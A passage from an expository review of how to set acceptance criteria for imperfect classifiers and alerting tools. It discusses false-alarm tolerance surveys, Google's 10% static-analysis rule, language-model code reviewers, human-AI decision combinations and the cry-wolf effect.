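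| Application | Weight on PPV (α) | False alarms as bad as one miss, at a PPV of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Location tracker | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Alarm that sends a text (first group) | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| Alarm that sends a text (second group) | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| Alarm that calls the police | 0.53 | 1.4 |

The last column follows from the formula, in which one extra miss lowers the score about as much as [1/(α × PPV) − 1] extra false alarms.

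People accepted more false alarms when the same classifier triggered a text message than when it triggered a call to the police. Kay and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer may be able to make a weak classifier acceptable by choosing a less disruptive response.

The results are hard to believe as estimates of how bad errors are, though. They imply that a missed intruder is only as bad as two or three unnecessary texts, but someone who had thought about being burgled would presumably put up with many more texts to avoid a miss. The ratings probably reflect a general impression of quality more than a comparison of harms. The implied ratio also depends on how good the tool is, which is the same problem as with F1. For the second group's text alarm, the ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.8 if the PPV falls from 80% to 50%. The survey also didn't cover PPVs below 50%, so it provides little evidence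 about tools for rare conditions, such as settings A and B in the running example (PPVs of 15.4% and 41.4%).

Kay and colleagues also tested whether answers about imaginary tools predict opinions of real ones. They asked 22 people to rate the weather apps they used, whose record of predicting rain in Seattle was known, and then to rate imaginary versions. People rated the real apps more favourably than imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy affected their ratings of real apps less. After correcting for both effects, the model predicted people's ratings of their own apps with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. This was only slightly better than guessing the median rating every time, which was off by 1.09. The improvement was small partly because nearly everyone found their own app acceptable, and anyone who didn't may have stopped using it.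 Both sets of ratings measured opinions, so they don't show whether people would act on the forecasts.

Kay and colleagues acknowledge that, without data from real use, developers can't tell from the survey how acceptable a tool will be. They recommend using the survey to decide which errors to reduce.

### Google's 10% rule

Google bases its criterion on what users do. Its engineers use static analysis tools, which look for likely bugs in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get engineers to use one such tool, FindBugs.

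In 2006, Google ran FindBugs every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Finally, the team posted warnings as comments during code review, when a colleague checks a change before it is added to the codebase. Google dropped this system in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in it after seeing too many warnings they didn't act on.

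Many of the warnings in 2009 pointed to real bugs that weren't important enough to fix, so counting only incorrect warnings would have understated the problem. Google instead counts "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers take no positive action on. These include correct warnings that developers misunderstand and ignore, but not incorrect warnings that lead them to make the code easier to read.

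A check that runs during code review must produce fewer than 10% effective false positives. A check that stops code from compiling must produce none, because a mistake would hold up correct code.

The argument for a low limit is about trust. Google's managers generally don't require engineers to use static analysis, and Sadowski and colleagues warn that if a tool wastes their time, "developers will lose faith and ignore results". Without this effect the limit would be hard to justify. A team that rejects a check whose warnings are useful 85% of the time is acting as if one useless warning were worse than 5.7 missed problems, although a developer can dismiss a warning in seconds. The limit makes more sense if each useless warning also causes developers to ignore useful ones, including those from other checks. (Experiments on how people respond to false alarms come later.)

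Google's experience supports having a low limit, but there is less evidence for setting it at 10%. Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author initially chose that number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. A limit of 5% or 15% might have worked as well.

### How Google measures the rate

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe the platform that now shows these warnings during code review. Before a check goes live, its authors run it on existing code and inspect a sample of the results by hand. Once it is live, reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and the author of the code can click "Apply fix" if the tool suggests one. The platform then calculates

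not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ all clicks on the three buttons.

If the rate reaches 10%, the check goes on probation and its writers must show that they are improving it. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may turn the check off immediately, though it usually works with them to fix the problem. The platform's overall rate was typically around 5% in 2014, and Google later reported an effective false-positive rate just below 5%.

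Even mistaken complaints can help a team improve a check, so a team that counts only incorrect warnings can miss useful changes. One check warned developers who passed too many arguments to a function that formats text. About once a week, someone reported that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, but developers didn't realise that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this to the message and the complaints stopped.

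However, the not-useful rate is based on clicks, so it doesn't measure effective false positives as defined. Over 90 days, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, of which 716 received a "Please fix" click and 48 a "Not useful" click. Most of the others were on lines the developer hadn't changed, where code review hides findings by default, but the team couldn't tell how many findings developers saw. A warning that a developer reads and ignores is an effective false positive but doesn't count towards the rate. Many developers also fix problems before a reviewer sees them, and those successes don't count either. The true rate could therefore be well above or below 5%.

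Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure of quality but consider them a good signal of annoyance. If the limit is meant to keep developers from losing patience, annoyance may be the right thing to measure.

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues cite a report from Coverity, which makes a commercial analyser, suggesting that developers ignore a tool once they think more than 30% of its warnings are false. They also cite Facebook's fix rate, the share of findings that developers fix. It rose from around 20% to over 70% when Facebook showed the same findings during code review instead of separately, for example in a list of open issues. Neither figure is a target, but Facebook's shows why a fix-rate target is risky. A company that required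 a 50% fix rate would have approved the tool if it showed findings during code review and rejected it if it showed them separately, although the findings were equally accurate.

### Language models as code reviewers

Language models now write review comments too, and companies often judge them by how many comments developers accept or resolve. The published rates vary widely:

- *iCodeReviewer* looks for security problems. In one production line, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java, according to *iCodeReviewer* (2025). The previous tool's rates were about 49% and 39%.
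- At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, a figure cited by Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*.
- Google's AutoCommenter checks code against the company's written best practices. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives its estimated resolution rate as nearly 40%.
- CodeRabbit is a commercial reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 of its reviews that had received feedback from developers in 239 GitHub repositories. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest.

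All of these are below 90%, but most aren't comparable with Google's not-useful rate, which leaves out warnings that nobody clicked on. The CodeRabbit figures come closest, because they include only reviews that developers responded to. Excluding the discussions, developers rejected 61% of these reviews, far above the 25% at which Google may turn off a check immediately. The rejection rate for all of CodeRabbit's reviews could be lower, because developers who simply fix a problem may be less likely to reply than those who disagree. Developers rejected suggestions mainly because they were wrong, redundant, out of scope or at odds with the developer's intent.

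Language models would struggle to meet a 10% limit even if developers acted on every correct comment. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on programs known to be correct or defective. When asked only for a verdict, the models wrongly accepted 1.0% of defective programs and wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct ones. At these rates, if 10% of the programs a team submits are defective, only about half of the rejections will be right. About half of the programs would have to be defective for 90% of the rejections to be right. The share of correct programs rejected rose to 14.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and to 16.0% with the fullest prompt.

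Each conventional check looks for one kind of problem, so Google can turn off a bad check and keep the others. This is harder with a language model, which can comment on almost anything. One alternative is to predict which comments developers will reject and hide those. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* reports F1 scores of up to 76% for such predictions.

### Do people demand fewer errors from AI than from humans?

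When a new algorithm for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues realised they hadn't decided how many errors would be acceptable. They polled radiology staff, including secretaries and administrators, at a morning meeting. On average, the staff would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023).

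The algorithm's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, almost twice what the staff would accept from AI. Human readers in a research setting disagreed with experts in 10–14% of cases. The poll was small and informal, and its averages cover 44 people, excluding one who would have accepted 80% errors from AI and 30% from humans. Including that person raises the averages to about 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for humans. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

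Specialists also set high standards. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) covered 632 eye doctors, radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists in Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 80.1% wanted a tool that helps specialists make a diagnosis to perform better than the average specialist, and 64.1% wanted the same of a screening tool. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) found that 52% of 122 Australian dermatologists wanted diagnostic support to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, while 38% wanted this for screening by non-specialists. Almost no dermatologist meets that standard if it is taken literally. Most of the specialists invited to these surveys didn't respond, so those who did may have had unusually strong views.

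Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they saw mistakes as human and expected technology to work. Two of them also worried that an AI's mistakes could be systematic, whereas a single radiologist would miss only a few cancers in a day. This concern is reasonable, since a fault in widely used software could affect many patients before anyone noticed. It is a reason to monitor the software and test it on different groups of patients, as well as to require a lower average error rate.

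The largest of these surveys, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), found no consistent difference between the errors people would accept from algorithms and from human experts. It randomly assigned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany to answer questions about either algorithms or experts who assess job applicants, offenders and people's health behaviour. Lenskjold and colleagues asked the same people about both, which encourages people to compare them and may explain part of the gap they found.

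People thought that algorithms got about a quarter of decisions wrong, but the error rates they would accept were 14 to 21 percentage points lower. Most also overestimated the accuracy of a widely used algorithm for predicting reoffending.

The credit-scoring answers show how much a stated tolerance depends on which error rate the question is about. Of every 1,000 borrowers, about 21 default within a year. On average, people wanted the algorithm to catch 20 of the 21 and would accept false alarms for 58 of the other 979. That sounds strict, but only 20 of the 78 people flagged would actually default, a PPV of 26%. Rebitschek and colleagues also calculated the PPV implied by each person's answers, and the average of those was 63%. (The two figures differ because people who would accept very few false alarms pull up the average PPV.)

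Patients may care more about whether someone checks the result than about who produced it. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of whom had macular disease, to rank different ways of reading eye scans. The error rate and the presence of a second reader mattered most to them, and whether a human or AI read the scan first mattered least. AI was almost as welcome as a human as the second reader. According to the fitted scores, people would prefer a reading with a 20% error rate and a human check to one with a 5% error rate and no check. This may mean that they expected the checker to catch most of the errors, or that they found the check reassuring in itself. But more than half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and some found the ranking too difficult.

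### Problems with judging a tool by its users' reactions

A developer may ignore a warning and still agree with it. Luo and colleagues, who work at Amazon, point out that fix rates favour problems that are easy to fix. Developers can usually remove a password from their code straight away, but replacing a weak encryption method may take weeks because other software may depend on it. A developer might leave the old code alone but use a stronger method in the next project. The warning would have been useful, but it would lower the fix rate and count as an effective false positive under Google's definition.

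Luo and colleagues tried to measure this kind of learning. They tracked developers who had received a warning from one of five rules and checked what happened when they next wrote code that the rule applied to. If the new code followed the rule without a warning, they counted it as a "true negative". One rule, about programs that leave files open, produced warnings for 246 developers, 142 of whom (58%) fixed the problem. Later, 62 of the 246 wrote relevant code again. Of these, 48 followed the rule without needing a warning, 4 fixed the problem after a warning and 10 ignored the warning.

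The fix rate in this second round was only 29% (4 of 14), although 77% of the developers no longer needed the warning. Developers who agree with a rule stop triggering it, so over time the warnings go mostly to those who disagree. A useful rule can therefore have a falling fix rate. All five rules had long-term fix rates of around 20%, but they differed clearly on the new measure. Among developers who wrote relevant code at least three times, 19% left at least half of their later cases unfixed under the open-files rule, compared with 81% under a rule about checking who owns a storage location.

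This measure is better than the fix rate alone, but it doesn't prove that the warnings taught anyone anything. The study had no comparison group of developers who hadn't received a warning, and some of those who were warned may have already known the rule and broken it once by mistake. Luo and colleagues say they didn't intend any of the results to be statistically significant. The measure also assumes the rule is worth following, but developers can learn to obey a pointless one.

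The opposite problem is that developers may act on trivial warnings. Of the 716 daily "Please fix" clicks on Tricorder, 416 were for findings from style checkers. Google tries to keep out trivial checks by also having experts judge, before a check goes live, whether it could significantly affect code quality. Companies that copy only the 10% limit could end up with a popular tool that has little effect on code quality.

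A comment can also be marked resolved when the problem remains. Alenezi describes a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. Reformatting the line can make the reviewer's comment appear outdated without changing what the function does, and a later change might reject negative numbers but still accept zero. Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the relevant lines have changed. When the problem was still present, the rule wrongly treated the comment as resolved 72.9% of the time. The programs were small and written for the test, so this figure isn't an estimate for real projects, but it is a reason not to assume that developers fixed 73.8% of the problems found at Beko.

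The most serious limitation is that users can't react to a warning they never receive. Google's rule limits useless warnings but sets no minimum sensitivity, so a check that finds one bug in a hundred can pass. This may be reasonable at Google, where tests and human reviewers catch many of the bugs that static analysis misses and engineers can usually fix the rest cheaply after release. Sadowski and colleagues note that the balance of costs and benefits may be very different for aerospace software or medical devices.

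In the running example, the same rule would do more harm than setting B. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, setting B's model could reach a PPV of 90% only with a threshold so high that it found about 29 of the 100 real cases, with 3 false alarms. The tool would look excellent to users because about 90% of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss about 71 real cases. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the total harm would equal that of 713 false alarms, compared with 399 for setting B.

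Finding out how much a tool misses requires testing it on cases with known answers. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes a company that did this for language models used to filter out false alarms from static analysis. The best method was right about 93–94% of the time, but its sensitivity was below the 90% that the company expected, so people still had to review some warnings.

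## How accurate must advice be before it helps?

A tool can be popular without improving anyone's decisions. An acceptance criterion can instead require that people decide better with the tool than without it. Testing this requires a separate experiment for each tool, so researchers have looked for a level of accuracy above which advice usually helps.

### The 70% figure

A widely cited answer is that advice must be at least 70% accurate. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, collected 16 human-factors studies with 35 comparisons of people's performance with and without an automated aid. In each study, users could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes.

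Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because one aid did significantly better or worse than another that already scored 1 or −1. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' accuracy, which human-factors papers call reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. On this analysis, an aid that is right less than 70% of the time is more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

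Scoring by statistical significance is crude because significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. A large benefit in a small experiment may score 0 even though a trivial one in a huge experiment scores 1.

### The FAA's conflict probe

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked into using a figure like this as a pass mark. Its conflict probe predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The alerts appeared only on a secondary display, which a busy controller working alone rarely looks at. The FAA wanted to add them to the main radar display, but controllers generally thought too many were false.

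Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, first redid the meta-analysis more strictly. They kept nine of the 16 studies, dropped the rest mostly because they had no proper unaided comparison, and added three others. This gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Instead of counting significant results, they measured the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations (d, which is unrelated to d′). The fitted line was

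d = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64,

which crosses zero at an accuracy of 65%. The 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%. The lower end is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common.

Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm. They came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate. In both, participants did several tasks at once, and the harm was to a lower-priority one. The largest benefits were among novices doing only an artificial visual search. The line may therefore partly reflect how busy participants were, as well as how good the aids were.

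Aids with the same accuracy had very different effects. Aids that were right 67% of the time improved performance by about 3 standard deviations in one visual search experiment, but by 0.07 among certified air traffic controllers. Neither sensitivity nor PPV reliably predicted the benefit. In one experiment an aid with a PPV of 23% improved performance by 1.0 to 1.8 standard deviations, and in another an aid with a PPV of 94% reduced it by 0.4 to 0.7. PPV may still matter within a single task (the next section covers how it affects compliance), but a dozen studies this different can't show whether it does.

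### How the probe both passed and failed

Rein and colleagues then calculated the probe's accuracy from engineering tests on recorded traffic, in which the engineers had shifted flight times to create conflicts. The table shows the best result that improved versions of the software achieved on each measure.

| | Washington | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.0% | 98.9% |
| PPV | 19.8% | 24.5% |
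| Accuracy, counting all correct silences | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy, counting no correct silences | 19.2% | 24.4% |

The probe passed easily if all correct silences counted and failed badly if none did. The pass mark was uncertain, with an interval of 39% to 72%, but both results fell outside that interval, so the uncertainty did not change either outcome.

A correct silence here means that two aircraft stayed far enough apart and the probe gave no alert. The Washington tests included every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, including many that wouldn't concern controllers at all. Engineers could raise the probe's measured accuracy without changing any alerts by widening that boundary, because the tests would then count more correct silences.

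Any tool for a rare condition has this problem. If correct silences don't count, setting A's accuracy in the running example drops from 95% to 15% (90 ÷ 595). If they do count, even a tool that never issues an alert passes a 70% criterion. Some of the experiments behind the crossover figures reported no correct silences, while in others they made up as much as 95% of events, so the 65% and 70% figures are averages over different measures.

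A universal figure also leaves out how well people do without help. Rein and colleagues noted that most participants in the 12 studies were not experts and had plenty of room to improve. Experienced controllers already perform well, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might hinder them. Rein and colleagues concluded that 65% may not be an appropriate standard and recommended testing the probe with controllers.

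In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) planned to vary the accuracy of alerts to find the minimum that air traffic controllers would accept. Eight controllers each worked 12 simulated sessions, but a set-up error fixed the main settings and left the alerts less accurate than those already in use.

The controllers used the probe anyway when it was on the main display. After giving an aircraft a poor altitude instruction, they corrected it in less than half the time. But observers rated the controllers' awareness of the traffic slightly lower, because the controllers tended to react to alerts instead of looking for conflicts themselves. All eight controllers belonged to a national team of users advising on the software, so they may not have been typical.

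The simulation also showed that controllers did not always share the software's definition of an error. One asked why there was no red alert for two aircraft due to pass about 6 miles apart. Under the 5-mile rule the software was correct to give none, but the controller regarded this as a miss. Others wanted warnings at distances ranging from 5.5 to 8 miles. Under a wider definition of a conflict, some of the software's false alarms would count as hits, and some cases where it correctly gave no alert would count as misses.

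### Better than what?

If no accuracy figure can show that a tool helps, evaluators have to measure how well people decide when they use it. The result depends on whether the evaluators compare a person using the tool with the person alone, the tool alone, or the better of the two.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate tool for different tasks. These are the results for two of them:

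| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Tool alone | 73% | 73% |
| Aided person | 69% | 90% |
| Aided person compared with person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Aided person compared with tool alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Aided person compared with the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

The tool would pass a 70% criterion in both tasks, and it made people more accurate in both. But with hotel reviews, the tool alone was more accurate than people using its advice.

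Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" to mean that a person with a tool does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair does better than either the person or the tool alone. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity", which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines by comparing the team's error with the errors of the human and the AI. Synergy was possible for both the hotel reviews and the bird images. If the person and the tool had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the tool.

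### What the meta-analyses found

The 2024 paper combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which AI agents find new papers and extract the results. The newer meta-analysis covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the 2024 paper. The differences below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

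| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aided person compared with person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Aided person compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results in the first comparison | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both periods, people usually did the task better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so a person who was worse than the AI could still overrule it.

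*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 paper found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022–23 alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores tends to be the one raised by chance. In the 2026 data, smaller experiments reported larger benefits over the person alone, so the 0.53 may be too high. The newer analysis also excludes simple predictive models and includes creative tasks, so it is less relevant to advisory classifiers than its size suggests.

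Even a tool that is better than its users may not help them. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed no more accurately with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model alone outperformed the doctors. It also cites a study by McDuff and colleagues in which a language model did make doctors more accurate.

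Combinations can succeed, too. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who saw a language model's recommendations for stock orders scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 of the better of the person and the model. (The "person alone" in this study still had advice from a conventional ordering algorithm.)

People aided by AI may usually fail to beat the better of the two alone because experiments give them little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answer after each case. Compared with the better of the two alone, aided people did 0.17 standard deviations worse without this feedback and 0.12 better with it, though both estimates are compatible with no effect.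 The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, with aided people doing 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it.

No experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. If feedback does matter, the pessimistic average may still roughly apply to jobs where people rarely find out whether they were right.

### How well people combine advice with their own judgement

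Feedback doesn't always lead people to make the best use of an aid. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had 113 participants, in three experiments, judge whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they were told after every trial whether they had been right. They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, and most would still have done better by copying it.

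Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on what they could have achieved. If the person and the aid make independent errors and each provides a score, the best strategy is to average the scores, giving more weight to the better judge. The result is

d′ of the best combination = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²).

The aid had a d′ of 3 and the typical participant about 2, so combining their judgements perfectly would have given a d′ of about 3.6. With the two colours equally common, that means about 4 errors per 100 images. Copying the aid would have meant 7, and the participants made about 10.

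Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' performance with that of seven strategies for combining two judgements. The table shows how far above or below the participants' d′ each strategy's d′ would have been.

| Strategy | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two scores, weighted by how good each judge is | +1.00 |
| Average the two scores equally | +0.92 |
| Adjust your own threshold by the ideal amount after seeing the aid's answer | +0.69 |
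| Answer "orange" if either of you thinks so | +0.46 |
| Let the better judge decide every case | +0.29 |
| When you disagree, side with the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| When you disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

Only the coin toss did clearly worse than people did. Siding with the aid 93% of the time predicted their d′ fairly well, so designers could use it as a rough forecast, but people agreed with the aid much less often than that strategy requires, so they weren't following it. More plausibly, they adjusted their own threshold after seeing the aid's answer, as in the third strategy, but only about half as far as they should have.

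The strategies that average scores work only if the aid gives more than a yes or no. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, but people seem to have ignored it. Their d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 with the number and by 0.55 without it. Equal weighting would have worked almost as well as ideal weighting, so difficulty finding the right weights doesn't explain the failure.

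*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* used a more realistic task and replicated the finding that people use aids inefficiently. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do.

The upper limit itself will often be lower in practice. The aid in the dots experiments made errors that were unrelated to the image, whereas a radiologist and a model may struggle with the same scans. For two equally good judges, the best combination multiplies d′ by √(2 ÷ (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the errors in their scores. Two judges, each with a d′ of 2, could reach 2.83 together if their errors were independent, but only 2.31 if the correlation were 0.5. A tool that makes different mistakes from its users can therefore be more useful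 than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

These models also show why there is no natural accuracy at which advice starts to help. An ideal user gives weak advice little weight and never does worse for having it, unless reading it takes time or attention from something else. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% or 96% accuracy improved people's performance, while one with 60% accuracy did not. But even perfect use of the 60% aid would raise the d′ of someone who starts at 2 only to about 2.06.

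*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people and found that they fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. With less reliable aids, people may rely on the advice too much. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, warn that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. Both problems could arise because people adjust too little to how good the advice is. If so, developers can't assume that decisions will improve as much as the model does.

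### Choosing the comparison

If a person has to make the decision for legal, ethical or safety reasons, the useful comparison is between the person using the tool and the person alone. The tool for detecting fake hotel reviews would pass this test, and it would not matter that the tool does better by itself. "Alone" should mean the way people currently work, including any software or second opinion they already have, so that the comparison measures only what the new tool adds.

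An organisation that could let the tool decide, but is considering paying someone to review its output, should compare the aided person with the tool alone. In the hotel example, the reviewer makes the results 4 points worse. A reviewer might still be useful, for example to catch a fault that suddenly makes the tool wrong about everything, but an experiment in which the tool works normally can't show whether the reviewer would notice. The organisation would have to test that by introducing faults.

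If the organisation can use the person, the tool or both, the combination has to beat the better of the two. Which is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that, in the running example, a person alone makes 25 misses and 198 false alarms, and the same person with the tool makes 16 misses and 230 false alarms. The last three columns give the total harm from errors, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

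| | Misses | False alarms | Miss = 1 false alarm | Miss = 10 | Miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 25 | 198 | 223 | 448 | 1,448 |
| Tool alone, setting A | 10 | 495 | 505 | 595 | 995 |
| Tool alone, setting B | 30 | 99 | 129 | 399 | 1,599 |
| Aided person | 16 | 230 | 246 | 390 | 1,030 |

If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the best option is for the person to decide with the tool's advice. If a miss is as bad as 50, the tool should decide alone at setting A. Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, and by that measure the advice appears to make the person's decisions worse. The meta-analyses combine many performance measures, most of which don't reflect how bad each error is in a particular job. A tool that shows no synergy in an experiment may therefore still be worth using, and one that shows synergy may not be. Whoever runs the comparison should decide beforehand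 how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and should let the tool use its best threshold when it works alone.

Better decisions don't always lead to better outcomes, since a correct diagnosis may not change the treatment. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) recommends testing medical AI alone, people alone, and people with AI, and measuring the effect on outcomes where relevant.

Organisations can also divide the work so that the person and the tool don't both judge every case in full, as some breast-screening trials have done. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed better results relative to both the person alone and whichever of the person or the tool did better alone. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 paper found just three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. But it is a reason to include a divided workflow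 in the comparison, especially when the tool is better than the people who would otherwise overrule it.

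## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

If false alarms make users stop responding to alerts, a lower threshold could flag more real cases and still lead users to respond to fewer of them. Researchers call this drop in response the cry-wolf effect, a name Schuler traces to a 1984 book by Breznitz. Concern about it is the main argument for Google's 10% limit on useless warnings.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites two laboratory studies from 1995 that found signs that false alarms make people less responsive. In one, by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly to alarms with a PPV of 39% or more, but slowly when the PPV was 25%. In the other, by Bliss and colleagues, people ignored more alarms as the PPV fell from 75% to 25%. Later experiments show that whether people respond late or not at all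 depends on what else they can do.

### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

Meyer, who distinguished compliance from reliance on silence, also suggested that false alarms reduce the first and misses reduce the second. An ideal user would behave this way, because false alarms lower the PPV, which matters once an alert has sounded, and misses lower the NPV, which matters while the tool is silent. If real users do the same, lowering the threshold will make them respond less readily to alerts, but it will also let them stop watching the raw data between alerts and do something else.

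Dixon and Wickens tested this in 2006 with people who flew a simulated drone while watching gauges for faults. An automated aid gave 10 correct warnings and either gave 5 false alarms or missed 5 faults. According to Schuler, the two kinds of error had largely separate effects, with false alarms hurting the monitoring and misses hurting the other tasks. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) instead reports that misses affected only people's reliance on the aid's silence, while false alarms seemed to affect both that reliance and compliance with its warnings, though the experiment was too small to be sure.

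Their own experiment made the contrast much larger. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials, half of them with a fault. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time but made opposite mistakes.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
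|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | 100% | 56% |
| Average time to respond to a correct alert | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any alert or fault | 243 | 182 |

The results for the miss-prone aid fit Meyer's claim. Students responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), but they tracked the target less well, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. The results for the false-alarm-prone aid don't fit. Students took about four times as long as those with the perfect aid to respond to its correct alerts. They also tracked worse while it was silent, although it never missed a fault and they knew which kind of mistake it made. They were worse at detecting faults than students with no aid.

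These students kept listening to the alerts, though. They reported a fault after 93% of the correct alerts and only 35% of the false ones, so they must often have read the gauge before answering. The false alarms did take up their time and attention.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations for why users relied less on the aid's silence. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so users may come to see the whole system as unreliable. Frequent alerts may also break their concentration. Or users may check the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert, which would be sensible with an aid that sounded on 72 of 80 trials. But that should have made their responses faster, and they were slower. With about eight students in each group, the experiment is too small to determine which explanation is right.

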